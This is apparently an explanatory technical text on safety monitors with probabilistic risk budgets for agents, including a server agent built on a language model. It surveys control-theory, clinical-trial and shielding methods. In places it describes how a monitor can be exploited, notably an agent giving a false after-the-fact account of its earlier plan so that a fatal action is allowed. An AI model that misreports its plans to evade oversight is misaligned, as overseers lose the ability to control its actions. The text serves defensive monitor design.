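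In a simulated test, a vehicle had to pass another one turning left at a junction, with a 1% limit on the total chance of a crash. Over 1,000 runs, the controller with a running budget crashed in 1.0% of them and the controller with a fresh limit in only 0.1%. The fresh limit looks better here because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the junction contained just one risky event, so the controller had no chance to use the same allowance twice. A test of a monitor for long jobs therefore has to include several separate dangers to show whether the monitor reuses its allowance.

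### Comparing the new plan with the old one

Planning again is safe under the rule from Wang and Gros, which compares each new plan with the one it replaces. Let R be a plan's remaining safety, the probability that it will avoid failure from the current state until the end of the mission. At step k, the rule requires

$$R_k^{\text{new}} \ge \gamma_k R_k^{\text{old}},$$

where γₖ is the fraction of the old plan's safety that the new plan must keep. If the initial plan was safe with probability S₀ and the mission has N steps, the whole run is then safe with probability at least

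$$S_0\,\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_{N-1}.$$

Wang and Gros prove this by induction. Let Qₖ be the probability, calculated at the start, that a run is safe if the monitor makes its first k revisions and then keeps its plan to the end. With no revisions this is S₀. Now compare a monitor that stops after k − 1 revisions with one that makes the k-th as well. They act identically until step k, so they reach the same states with the same probabilities. In each state that they can reach without failing, the new plan has at least γₖ times the remaining safety of the old one. Averaging over all those states, with failed runs counted as zero, gives

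$$Q_k = E[R_k^{\text{new}};\ \text{safe so far}] \ \ge\ \gamma_k\,E[R_k^{\text{old}};\ \text{safe so far}] = \gamma_k\,Q_{k-1}.$$

Applying this at each revision in turn gives the product.

On the racetrack, the old plan takes the second curve at 70 mph, so its remaining safety after the first curve is 100%. A new plan that takes the second curve at 90 mph has a remaining safety of 90%. The rule allows the new plan only if γ is 0.9 or less. With γ at 0.9, it guarantees a total safety of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which is the true figure. If total safety has to stay at 90%, γ must be 1 and the car has to slow down for the second curve.

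For a server job of 20 commands, suppose the initial plan is 97% safe and the company requires 95%. The monitor can revise the plan before every command except the first, so there are 19 revisions. If they all have the same fraction, it must be

$$\gamma = \left(\frac{0.95}{0.97}\right)^{1/19} \approx 0.9989.$$

Suppose things have gone well by the tenth command, and the old plan's remaining safety is now 99.5%. The new plan must then be at least 99.39% safe. A fresh limit of 95% would let the agent raise its remaining risk to 5% because it had been lucky so far. Suppose instead that the backup turns out to be damaged, and the old plan's remaining safety is only 90%. The new plan must then be at least 89.9% safe. A fresh limit of 95% might be impossible to meet, but the monitor can always satisfy the rule by keeping the old plan.

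Wang and Gros fix the fractions before the mission starts, so if a revision gives up less safety than its fraction permits, later revisions cannot use the difference. By a similar argument, a monitor can choose the fractions as it goes. Let G be the product of the actual ratios of new to old remaining safety over the revisions so far, and let L be the current plan's remaining safety divided by G, or 0 after a failure. While the monitor keeps a plan, its remaining safety is constant on average. When the monitor revises the plan, the remaining safety and G change by the same factor, so L stays the same. L is therefore a martingale that starts at S₀, and in a run that ends safely its final value is 1/G.

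If the company requires a total safety of S, the monitor must keep G at or above S/S₀ in every run. L then ends at no more than S₀/S in safe runs and at 0 in the others. Because its average is still S₀, at least a fraction S of the runs must be safe. In the server job, the monitor could keep the original plan through 18 opportunities to revise it and give up the whole allowance, about 2.1% of the remaining safety, at the last one. It could also switch to a safer plan and later give up the improvement.

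In Wang and Gros's simulation, the initial plan had to be 98% safe and each of ten revisions had a fraction of 0.99, which guarantees at least an 88.63% chance of success. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded. The gap is mostly due to their cautious planning method, which made the plans much safer than the rule required, so the simulation is consistent with the theorem but barely tests it.

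The monitor also needs an old plan whose safety it can calculate. Wang and Gros calculate it by simulating the plan many times from the current state. An agent built on a language model may have no such plan, because it chooses each command only after reading the output of the last one. The monitor could instead use a plan it can enforce itself, such as an approved list of commands followed by the fallback. If it compares against the fallback alone, the result is the charging rule again.

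### The flat tyre

Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object to relying on a guarantee made at the start. They criticise controllers that respond to a bad state by planning as if the system were still in a better one. A driver with a flat tyre is not helped by knowing that a puncture was unlikely when the journey began. Fiacchini and colleagues would rather start every plan from the measured state and, if the original constraints cannot be met from there, relax them as little as possible.

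They are right that the monitor has to act on the real state of the server. But relaxing the constraints changes what counts as a failure, so their guarantee covers only the relaxed constraints. Wang and Gros's rule uses the real state and keeps the guarantee for the original constraints, because it evaluates both plans from that state.

The rule has a weakness in very bad states. Bartos, Didier and colleagues (2025) use a similar comparison in *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees*, where a new plan must be at least as likely as the old one to satisfy each constraint, given everything observed so far. They note that if the old plan is certain to violate a constraint, the comparison does not restrict the new plan. A monitor that followed only the rule could then do anything, even if a safer plan was available. The monitor should therefore treat the rule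 as a minimum. When the chance of staying safe is low, it should look for the safest plan or switch to the fallback.

Bartos and colleagues tested their method on a simulated building in which the room had to have at least a 70% chance of being above 21°C at each time step. In 5,000 runs, the room was warm enough at the worst step 69.4% of the time with one version of the method and 69.7% with another, both within sampling error of 70%. An older method without the same guarantee reached 91.2% but cost slightly more to run. The new method can thus use nearly all of the permitted risk. However, the 70% requirement applies to each time step separately, so meeting it guarantees little about the chance that the room stays warm throughout.

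### Letting the tolerated risk rise and fall

Huynh, Kogan and Frazzoli (2013), in *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management*, had earlier described the tolerated risk itself as a martingale. Instead of holding the limit fixed, their controller carries a tolerance q along with the state of the system. The tolerance starts at the risk budget δ, stays between 0 and 1, and never changes on average. It must also be 1 at the end of any run that fails. The bound follows in one line:

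$$P(\text{failure}) \le E[q_{\text{end}}] = q_0 = \delta.$$

They also prove the converse, that any strategy that keeps the total risk within δ has a tolerance of this kind, even if it wasn't designed with one. The probability of eventual failure given the history is a martingale. Adding whatever part of δ the strategy leaves unused, and freezing the total if it reaches 1, gives the tolerance. Huynh and colleagues work in continuous time, where the tolerance moves without jumps. In a job with separate steps, it could jump past 1, but capping it there gives a supermartingale, which is enough for the bound.

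So the monitor can raise its tolerance after one outcome of a step only if it would lower it after other possible outcomes, which means fixing the budget for each outcome in advance. Huynh and colleagues mention a robot that becomes more cautious among obstacles and bolder in open space. The refund breaks this rule because it raises the tolerance to 1 if the command fails and does not lower it if the command succeeds.

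Newer controllers do not necessarily bound the chance of failure over the whole run. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Marques Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) describes a controller that decides at every step how to divide a vehicle's risk over the next ten steps and how strongly to correct for disturbances. In the paper's example, each plan may carry a 15% risk of breaking the position constraints. The paper's contribution is to make this planning faster. With one obstacle, the fastest version took about 0.35 seconds on average to compute a plan, compared with 224 seconds for an exhaustive search.

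The 15% covers the ten steps of a single plan. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg state no bound for the whole journey and say they did not address whether a valid plan will still exist at the next step. If ten successive plans each put the whole 15% into their first step, the chance of failure would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. This is a worst case rather than an estimate for their vehicle, since there are reasons to spread the risk.

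Another option is to account for all the risk before the run. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) calculates, at the required confidence level, how far the system may stray from its predicted path over the whole run, and tightens the constraints by that margin. The controller can then replan at every step without using up more risk, because every plan relies on the same margin. This works if the controller's actions barely affect the disturbances, which is more plausible for wind acting on a vehicle than for a server whose risks depend on the agent's commands.

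### Redesigning a clinical trial halfway through

Medical statisticians face almost the same problem. A trial has a fixed limit, often 2.5%, on the probability of declaring an ineffective treatment effective. Researchers may want to change the number of patients or the schedule after seeing the first results. If they then apply a fresh 2.5% limit to the rest of the trial, the total probability of that error can exceed the original limit.

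Under Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer's conditional error principle, from 2001, researchers who change a trial's design partway through first calculate the original design's conditional error. This is the probability that the original design would end in a false positive, given the results so far and assuming that the treatment doesn't work. The new design's conditional error must not be higher. *Efficient adaptive designs for clinical trials of interventions for COVID-19* (2020) explains that this is valid even if the original design included no interim analysis. The principle works for the same reason as Wang and Gros's rule with γ = 1. Averaged over all possible interim results, the original design's conditional error is 2.5%, so a new design that never exceeds it also has an average of at most 2.5%.

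A simple trial shows how much the permitted error depends on the interim results. Suppose the researchers planned a single test after all patients had been treated, and they look at the data halfway. The results so far give a score z, which has a standard normal distribution if the treatment doesn't work. The original test would end in a false positive with probability

$$A(z) = 1-\Phi(1.96\sqrt{2}-z),$$

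where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Halfway score z | Error still permitted | Fresh limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no sign of benefit) | 0.28% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 2 (strong sign of benefit) | 22% | 2.5% |

If the halfway score is 0, a fresh limit of 2.5% is about nine times too high. If the score is 2, the researchers may run the rest of the trial with a 22% chance of a false positive, because such a score is rare when the treatment doesn't work. Suppose they either keep the original test or discard the halfway results and start a new 2.5% test on the remaining patients, always choosing whichever gives the higher chance of a positive result. Their overall false positive rate is then about 4.2%, because they keep the benefit of a lucky first half but get a fresh budget after an unlucky one.

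The principle requires a complete original design, because the conditional error cannot be calculated without one. *Sample Size Reassessment and Hypothesis Testing in Adaptive Survival Trials* describes a method in which researchers specify the sample size, the length of follow-up and the test at the outset. They may then choose the time of the interim analysis freely and redesign the trial without a prearranged rule. The protocol for the ELAIN trial of kidney replacement therapy, *Early versus late initiation of renal replacement therapy in critically ill patients*, permits a completely different design after an interim analysis if the conditional error stays the same.

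Alpha-spending is stricter. Before the trial, researchers choose a function that sets how much of the permitted error they can use by the time they have collected a given share of the data. *Graph Based, Adaptive, Multiarm, Multiple Endpoint, Two‐Stage Designs* gives an example with a total of 2.5%, of which the function allows 0.1525% at the halfway point. This leaves 2.3475% for the final analysis, and the researchers don't get the 0.1525% back if the halfway test finds nothing.

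Alpha-spending is like dividing a monitor's risk budget before the run. The conditional error principle instead lets researchers change the design in response to the actual results. They can also combine the two, using alpha-spending for the original design and conditional error for any later change. A monitor can likewise start with fixed shares of its budget and use conditional error if it later changes them.

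### Budgets that are meant to grow back

Some well-known methods can correctly restore a budget after good results because they guarantee something other than a bound on the total chance of failure. One is alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed in 2008 for testing a long series of hypotheses. Each test that finds nothing uses up some of the error budget, and each discovery restores some of it. A researcher who keeps making discoveries can therefore go on testing indefinitely.

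Alpha-investing limits, roughly, the expected number of false discoveries as a fraction of the expected number of all discoveries. If the limit is 5%, a researcher who makes 20 discoveries can expect about one to be false, and a researcher who makes 1,000 can expect about 50. Each new discovery allows for more errors because it increases the number the errors are divided by. The bound on failure doesn't divide by the number of successes, because a hundred successful package updates don't make the loss of the customer database any smaller.

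Adaptive conformal inference, the forecasting method of Gibbs and Candès, goes further and restores tolerance after every success. A forecaster predicts a range for each new value and adjusts the tolerated error rate a after seeing whether the value fell inside it. With a target of 5% and a step size of g, the rule is

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + g\,(0.05-e_t),$$

where e is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. If g is 0.01, each hit raises the tolerance by 0.05 percentage points and each miss lowers it by 0.95. Nineteen hits thus restore what one miss took away.

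In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès prove that the tolerance never falls below −g. If it drops below zero, the forecaster predicts a range so wide that it can't miss, and the tolerance recovers. The long-run guarantee follows by adding up the updates. After T steps,

$$\text{number of misses} = 0.05\,T + \frac{a_1-a_{T+1}}{g} \le 0.05\,T + \frac{a_1+g}{g}.$$

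If the tolerance starts at 5% and g is 0.01, a forecaster can miss at most 56 times in 1,000 steps, whatever the data. For the server job, even one miss would be too many. A later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods, which rule out long clusters of misses but not individual ones.

A tolerance that grows back can still be useful on the server for mistakes the company can undo. If a package update fails, the agent can usually reinstall the old version, so a failure rate of 5% may be acceptable. The monitor could adjust its tolerance for such mistakes after every success, while keeping a separate budget, which no success can refill, for permanent data loss.

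## Why must the budget for each possible outcome be fixed before the outcome is seen?

The total chance of failure depends on the risk the monitor would have allowed in every way the run could have gone, but the monitor sees only one of them. If it sets the budget after seeing the outcome, each possible budget can look acceptable on its own while all of them together exceed the limit. Setting a budget for every possible outcome in advance lets the monitor check that the total stays within the limit.

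Heck and colleagues use a small example to show the problem. A run begins with a fair coin toss, which leads to a left state or a right state. In both states the agent can take a harmless action or a fatal one, which always ends in failure. The risk budget is 50%.

| Action on the left | Action on the right | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 0% |
| Fatal | Harmless | 50% |
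| Harmless | Fatal | 50% |
| Fatal | Fatal | 100% |

The first three plans are within the budget. Now suppose the monitor decides only when the agent arrives. On the left, it calculates that the run had a 50% chance of getting there, so a fatal action adds only 50% to the total, and it allows the action. On the right, it allows the action for the same reason. An agent that always proposes the fatal action then fails in every run. Allowing the action on one side would have been within the budget if the monitor had been sure to refuse it on the other.

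### No monitor can allow every safe plan

A policy specifies what the agent will do after every possible history. It is safe if its total chance of failure is within the risk budget. An ideal monitor would keep every agent within the budget and never interfere with an agent whose policy is safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any budget strictly between 0% and 100%, there are systems in which no monitor can do both.

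The coin example is enough to prove this. Suppose the agent arrives on the left and proposes the fatal action. The monitor has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the monitor blocks the action, it interferes with the safe policy that is fatal only on the left. If it allows the action, it has to block the fatal action on the right, because otherwise an agent that takes the fatal action on both sides would get through. But then it interferes with the safe policy that is fatal only on the right.

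The same thing can happen with the server job's 5% budget. Suppose a check finds a damaged index in 5% of runs, a damaged log in another 5%, and nothing wrong in the rest. The agent knows a quick repair for each kind of damage, but both repairs always destroy the data. An agent that uses only one repair stays within the budget, but an agent that uses both has a 10% chance of failure. When the monitor finds a damaged index, it can't tell which of these agents it is monitoring.

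The conflict disappears if the budget is zero. Any action that could lead to failure is then unacceptable, whatever the agent would have done elsewhere, so the monitor can judge each action separately. This is why the first shields could be both perfectly safe and as permissive as possible.

The monitor lacks information about the agent, so more computing power would not help. If the monitor had the agent's full policy, it could calculate the total chance of failure before the run, but an agent built on a language model usually can't provide one.

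The best remaining option is what Heck and colleagues call a saturated monitor, a safe monitor that would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. The coin example has many. For any number p between 0 and 1, the monitor can let the agent take the fatal action with probability at most p on the left and at most 1 − p on the right. The total chance of failure is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 50%. The monitor can use any such p, but it has to set p before the coin lands.

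### Assuming the best or the worst about the other paths

A monitor that sees only one path has to assume something about the others. Heck and colleagues define one monitor that assumes the best case for the unseen paths and one that assumes the worst case.

The optimistic monitor keeps track of incurred risk. At step k, let V be the lowest probability of failure that any behaviour could achieve from the current state, and let Q be the lowest that is still achievable after the agent's action. The difference Q − V is the damage the action does to the best case. Incurred risk adds up these differences along the path, including the one for the proposed action, and weights each by the probability of the history h that came before it:

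$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_k P(h_k)\,(Q_k - V_k).$$

The monitor allows an action if the incurred risk is at most δ minus the initial value of V. Otherwise, it allows only the safest actions.

Without the weights, this would be the charging rule, with the safest available behaviour as the fallback. In the coin example, the charge for a fatal action is 100%, so a monitor that charges in advance refuses the action whichever way the coin lands. The optimistic monitor multiplies that 100% by the 50% chance of the coin landing that way, and allows the action in both cases.

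The weights are correct. In a job of limited length, the total chance of failure is exactly the starting value of V plus the sum of these weighted terms over all possible histories. The optimistic monitor goes wrong because it compares the sum along a single path with a budget meant for all of them. It also becomes more lenient as the run goes on, because any particular long history is improbable. After seven coin tosses, each history has a probability of 1/128, or about 0.8%, so the monitor would allow a fatal action under a budget of 1%. It would allow one after each of the 128 histories, so failure would be certain.

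The optimistic monitor never interferes with a safe policy, and it guarantees that the choices on the path it observes always match those of some safe policy. But a reckless agent can meet that second condition on every path and still fail every time.

The pessimistic monitor assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on every path it didn't take. It starts from the highest probability of failure that any behaviour could produce and subtracts the reductions from the agent's safe choices, with the same weights. It allows a risky action only if the result is within the budget δ. Suppose the worst possible behaviour has a 100% chance of failure, the budget is 50%, and the agent first chooses between two routes. If it takes a route on which even the worst behaviour fails only 40% of the time, the monitor can allow everything from then on. In the coin example the agent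 has no such choice, so the monitor blocks the fatal action whichever way the coin lands.

The pessimistic monitor keeps the total chance of failure within δ for every agent. It blocks an action only if the agent's observed choices are consistent with some unsafe policy. This condition rarely rules out blocking when the record is short, because almost any short record of good behaviour is consistent with a policy that is reckless in other situations.

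### Updating a safe monitor during a run

Heck and colleagues also build monitors that become more permissive with experience. The monitor starts with a list that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through records of what the agent proposed after each history. For each proposal, it calculates the highest chance of failure that any agent could reach if the list also contained that proposal. If that chance is within δ, the monitor adds the proposal to the list. The final list depends on the order in which the monitor considers proposals. In the coin example, whichever fatal action comes up first uses the whole budget, and the other stays blocked permanently.

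The monitor can update its list between runs. During a run, it keeps the list fixed and blocks any action not on it. After the run, it reviews the blocked actions and may allow them in later runs. The chance of failure in each run stays within δ because the same list applies whichever way the coin lands.

A monitor could block fewer actions by updating its list after every step, but Heck and colleagues prove that this can let unsafe policies through, even though every list the monitor uses is safe. In the coin example, a run that lands on the left starts with the cautious list. The monitor calculates that adding the fatal action there would bring the total chance of failure to 50%, so it allows the action. A run that lands on the right starts with the same list, and the monitor allows the other fatal action for the same reason. The two actions never appear on the same list, so the monitor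 never calculates their combined 100% chance of failure.

When a monitor revises its own rules while an agent is working, the procedure that produces the new rules is part of the monitor. Verifying that each new version is safe is not enough, because the bound also has to cover what the procedure would have done after every other possible outcome.

### What safety costs in permitted actions

The experiments measured the chance of failure and the share of the agent's actions that each monitor allowed. The tasks were moving through a slippery corridor with a pit, managing a battery-powered device, and making drone deliveries on a smaller and a larger map. The largest model had about 87,000 states. Greedy agents pursued reward and ignored safety, others had learned to be timid, and others acted at random. The table gives the chance of failure, with the share of allowed actions in brackets.

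| Task and agent | Budget | No monitor | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Updated between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 12.5% | 10.1% (21%) | 0% (2%) | 10.0% (20%) |
| Corridor, random | 10% | 73.3% | 73.2% (about 100%) | 0% (12%) | 9.8% (15%) |
| Battery, greedy | 5% | 47.9% | 16.1% (about 100%) | 0% (77%) | 4.7% (84%) |
| Smaller drone map, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 24.2% (about 100%) | 0% (21%) | 16.0% (54%) |
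| Larger drone map, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 58.6% (97%) | 0% (16%) | 19.7% (73%) |
| Larger drone map, random | 5% | about 100% | 78.2% (about 100%) | 0% (76%) | 4.2% (76%) |

The optimistic monitor was nearly useless for the random agents, as expected from the weights, because random choices quickly make every history improbable. On the larger drone map, the failure rate under this monitor was about 78% even with a budget of 1%. (In some rows it blocked almost nothing and still had a lower failure rate than the agent with no monitor, probably because Heck and colleagues simulated it in runs of 50 steps but calculated the figures without a monitor exactly.) Even with a budget of up to 20%, the pessimistic monitor allowed practically the same actions as a shield that tolerates no risk.

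The monitor that updated its list between runs stayed within the budget and often allowed many more actions. A version that Heck and colleagues built beforehand from a million recorded steps did slightly better. In the battery task, it used the full 5% budget and allowed 85% of the greedy agent's actions. A δ-shield with a fixed margin instead of a factor sometimes allowed more. With the greedy agent on the larger drone map and a 20% budget, it allowed 92% of actions and failed only 13.9% of the time. But in the battery task it blocked nothing, and the greedy agent failed 47.9% of the time whether the budget was 1%, 5% or 20%.

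The monitor that learned between runs was fast enough, making at least 700 decisions per second with less than 500 MB of memory in the main comparison. The number of histories is a bigger concern. In the battery task, the random agent failed 13.1% of the time without a monitor, already within a 20% budget, yet the history-based list built beforehand allowed only 84% of its actions. Presumably many of its histories had never come up before. A list based only on the current state allowed nearly all of the agent's actions. Long transcripts of commands and outputs almost never repeat exactly, so a monitor for a server agent would have to group histories in some way. Using only the current state does not always work, though. In the corridor, with a 10% budget, the current-state list allowed the greedy agent only 2% of its actions, compared with 20% for the history-based list.

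### A budget for every outcome

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by making the division of the budget part of the action. Before an action runs, every possible next state gets its own budget. ProbShield, the monitor that Goodall and Belardinelli compared with RECREG, works this way. If the present budget is q, and next state s has probability p(s) and gets budget q(s), the budgets must satisfy

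$$\sum_s p(s)\,q(s) \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s) \ge V(s),$$

where V(s) is again the lowest achievable probability of failure from s. In a state where failure has already happened, V is 1.

Suppose the current budget is 10% and an action has two equally likely outcomes. The monitor may commit in advance to a budget of 2% after one outcome and 18% after the other, because the average is 10%. It may not choose 10% and 18%, because the average would be 14%. A monitor that sets its budget after seeing the outcome can easily end up with the second pair, by keeping 10% if things go badly and raising it to 18% if they go well.

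The proof is a short induction. The claim is that from any state with budget q, the probability of failure within n steps is at most q. For n = 0 this is true because a state that has not failed has a failure probability of 0, and a failed state must have a budget of at least 1. Now suppose that the claim is true for n steps. The probability of failure within n + 1 steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of failure within n steps from there. Each of those is at most q(s), so

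$$P(\text{failure within } n+1 \text{ steps}) \le \sum_s p(s)\,q(s) \le q.$$

Because n was arbitrary, the bound holds for the whole run. In the terms of the earlier proofs, the budget is a supermartingale that starts at δ and is at least 1 once failure has happened.

Requiring q(s) to be at least V(s) counts immediate failure in full, because a failed state takes up a budget of 100%. It also ensures that the monitor always has an action that fits the budget, since the safest behaviour always does. For this, the monitor's values of V must not be too low. The usual way of computing V starts at zero and approaches the right answer from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a method that also provides a reliable upper limit.

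In the server job, this rule makes better use of the backup test than the charging rule did. Just before the test, the monitor had 4.0% left to spend and 0.5% in reserve for the fallback, or 4.5% in total. The test fails 10% of the time, and the monitor then has to use the fallback, which needs only the 0.5%. It can therefore promise up to 4.94% if the test passes, because

$$0.9 \times 4.94\% + 0.1 \times 0.5\% \approx 4.5\%.$$

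After setting aside the reserve again, the monitor has 4.44% to spend instead of 4.0%. The budget rises after good news because the monitor has already ruled out spending anything on commands after bad news, not because survived risk is refunded. If the monitor kept its 4.5% after a failed test, the average budget would be 0.9 × 4.94% + 0.1 × 4.5%, or about 4.9%.

The monitor can group a command's possible outputs instead of listing each one, here into "the test passes" and "anything else", as long as each group's budget covers the minimum risk of every state in the group. It does need the probability of each group. If the test actually passed 99% of the time, the same two promises would also average about 4.9%. The charging rule needs only an upper limit on each command's risk, so it is less efficient but easier to apply when these probabilities are uncertain.

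Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if V is exact, the best policy under their rule earns as much reward as the best of all safe policies. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the agent now gives the monitor information about what it will do on other paths. In the coin example, an agent that plans to take the fatal action on the left requests a budget of 100% there and 0% on the right. Another agent can request the reverse. The monitor can grant either request, but the agent has to make it before the coin lands and can't change it afterwards.

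In six variants of four simulated tasks, with limits between 0.1% and 5%, an agent trained under this monitor stayed within its limit throughout training. The largest task, a version of Pac-Man, had over 100,000 states even after Hamel-De le Court and colleagues left out details irrelevant to safety, such as coin positions. Two standard methods that learn to respect a limit during training, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, earned less reward in every task. The agent learned a little more slowly under the monitor than with no safety limit, and much more slowly in a task where it had to find a safe way around a lake of lava. These tests show that the method is practical at this scale, but the monitor had the true probabilities in all of them, so they don't show how it performs when the probabilities are wrong.

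### Why comparing a new plan with the old one is also valid

The rule from Wang and Gros requires a new plan to be at least nearly as safe as the old one from the current state. This rule meets the requirement that budgets be fixed before the outcome is seen, even though the monitor works out how much risk the new plan may carry only after seeing which state the run has reached. The old plan already specified what would happen after every outcome, so it had a definite chance of failure from every state the run could reach. Averaged over the possible next states, these chances equal the old plan's chance of failure now, so they are a valid set of budgets. They became fixed when the monitor adopted the old plan, and after the outcome the monitor only has to look up the budget for the state it is in.

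Suppose the old plan in the coin example takes the fatal action on the left and the harmless one on the right. If the coin lands on the right, the old plan is certain to be safe, so with γ = 1 the new plan must be too. If the coin lands on the left, the old plan is certain to fail, so the monitor may allow anything. The total chance of failure therefore stays at or below 50% however the agent revises its plan.

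This works only if the old plan is recorded before the coin lands. Afterwards, an agent might be able to write a convincing but false account of what it had planned. If the coin lands on the left, the agent can report that it had planned to take the fatal action on the left and a harmless one on the right. If the coin lands on the right, it can report the opposite. Both accounts describe safe plans, but a monitor that accepted them would allow the fatal action every time. Before each command runs, a monitor for a language-model agent should therefore store the plan it will use for comparison, including what that plan prescribes if the command goes badly.

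### Learned estimates and expected costs

All the monitors so far in this section need a model of the system. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, adapt the idea to systems without one. Their monitor, ProSh, limits an expected cost instead of a probability of failure. It learns from experience an estimate Q of the lowest future cost that is achievable, either after a given action or from a given state. The agent proposes an action together with a budget y for it. If the action a in state s leads to state s′, the next budget is

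$$y - Q(s,a) + Q(s').$$

For example, the agent asks for a budget of 10 for an action whose lowest achievable cost is 4. The action has no immediate cost and leads with equal probability to a state with a minimum cost of 2 or one with a minimum cost of 6. The next budget is 8 in the first state and 12 in the second, so the average is still 10. Because the formula is set before the action runs, it fixes a budget for every outcome without requiring a list of the outcomes or their probabilities.

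The agent has 6 more than the minimum in both states. The charging rule has the same effect, because it adjusts the fallback's reserve to suit the new state but leaves the rest of the budget unchanged. This is convenient, but the agent can't save its budget for the outcome where it would be most useful. In the coin example, the agent would have a budget of 50% on each side, so it could take the fatal action half the time on both sides, but it couldn't take it always on the left and never on the right. For this reason, ProSh's guarantee that the agent can still find the best safe policy covers only systems in which nothing is random. The ProSh paper suggests that a future version could learn how to divide the budget among the next states.

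The safety guarantee also becomes weaker. If the estimate Q is wrong by at most Δ, the expected cost can exceed the initial budget by

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is the discount factor, by which the method multiplies costs once for every step they lie in the future. The experiments used γ = 0.995, so the excess can be 400 times the error. With a cost limit of 10, an error of 0.025 would be enough to double the limit. In practice nobody knows Δ while the agent is learning.

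Discounting is a further problem for anyone who wants to limit the probability of failure. If failure costs 1 and ends the run, the expected cost without discounting equals the probability of failure. With a discount factor of γ = 0.995, a failure at step 500 adds only 0.08 to the cost. A limit of 5% on the expected discounted cost would then permit a 61% chance of losing the database at that step.

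ProSh performed well in six simulated robot tasks, each with three training runs per method. In two tasks where a robot had to move fast without breaking a speed limit, ProSh stayed within its safety limit throughout training. In two others, where the robot had to circle inside a boundary, it stayed within the safety limit after a few steps. In the last two, where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, ProSh sometimes exceeded the limit, though less than most of the other methods. PPO-Saute was the only method that always stayed safe in those two tasks, but it earned almost no reward. ProSh's violations are consistent with its guarantee, which depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate.

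*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar) uses nearly the same formula for agents that learn entirely from recorded data. It explains why the more obvious method, starting with the cost limit and subtracting each cost as it occurs, fails when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent with a budget of 5 takes an action that costs nothing immediately. The action leads with equal probability to a state with a minimum future cost of 2 or one with a minimum of 8. The average of these minimums is 5, so the action fits the budget. Simple subtraction leaves a budget of 5 in both states. In the bad state, the agent has to exceed this budget because the minimum is 8. In the good state, it may spend the full 5. The expected cost is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5, which is over the original budget. The paper's formula instead gives the two states budgets of 2 and 8, which average 5.

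They prove that their rule keeps the expected cost within the limit if the estimates of minimum cost are exact. As with ProSh, the rule may exclude some policies that would also have met the limit. But in a simulated grid where moves sometimes went in the wrong direction, their method earned only slightly less than the best possible policy, which they could calculate in that setting.

They also tested the method on 38 standard tasks, and its average cost stayed within the limit on every one. Each average covers three training runs, three cost limits and 20 trial runs for each combination. In one family of 21 tasks, the cost averaged 57% of the limit with a standard deviation of 68 percentage points, so some combinations probably exceeded it. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds only an expected cost.

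The most realistic test used about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The learned policy steered one ship in a simulator while the surrounding ships repeated their recorded routes. In the most congested fifth of the scenarios, the human captains came within 555 metres of another ship 30% of the time. The learned policy did so 26% of the time and reached its destination in 88% of the runs. Other methods had fewer close encounters, but the one with the lowest rate, 11%, never reached the destination. The learned policy's rate varied by about 3 percentage points between training runs, so part of its 4-point advantage over the captains may be chance.

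## Does stopping or restarting at a chosen moment weaken the bound?

Stopping a run early does not weaken the bound, as long as whoever stops it knows no more than the monitor. Restarting weakens it if each new run gets a fresh risk budget. A company that gives the server agent a new 5% budget for each of 14 runs accepts up to a 51% chance of losing data, because 1 − 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.51.

### Ending a run early

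Suppose an administrator may halt the server job at any moment. It seems possible that a clever or unlucky choice of moment could push the chance of failure above 5%. The optional stopping theorem rules this out. A stopping time is a moment picked by a rule that uses only the history so far. If M is a supermartingale that never goes negative, then for every stopping time τ

$$E[M_\tau] \le E[M_0].$$

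In general, the theorem requires a limit on how long the process can run before it stops. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) points out that this limit is unnecessary if the process can't go negative.

The bound can fail if negative values are allowed. With unlimited credit, the doubling gambler would be certain to leave one chip ahead, although every bet is fair. Similarly, suppose a monitor starts with a budget of 5%, allows a command that is certain to destroy the data, and subtracts 100% for it. The remaining budget is −95%, and adding 100% for the failure gives 5%, so the average has not risen even though failure was certain.

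Under the charging rule, M is the remaining budget B plus V, the probability of eventual data loss if the fallback takes over now. If someone ends the job at τ and the fallback takes over, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = E[V_\tau] \le \delta - E[B_\tau] \le \delta.$$

So the company can end the job because the agent is slow, the budget is nearly gone or the results look good enough, and the total chance of failure stays at or below 5%. This assumes that ending the job means switching to the fallback. Killing the process halfway through a database move is an action with its own risk, which the budget has to cover.

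### Approving a system after repeated looks

The statistics people use to approve a system often lack this protection. A conventional test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time if the researcher tests once, at a sample size fixed in advance. A researcher who tests after every batch of data and stops at the first significant result has many chances to get a false positive. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance of at least one false positive when two treatments are equally good.

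| Tests at the 5% level | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
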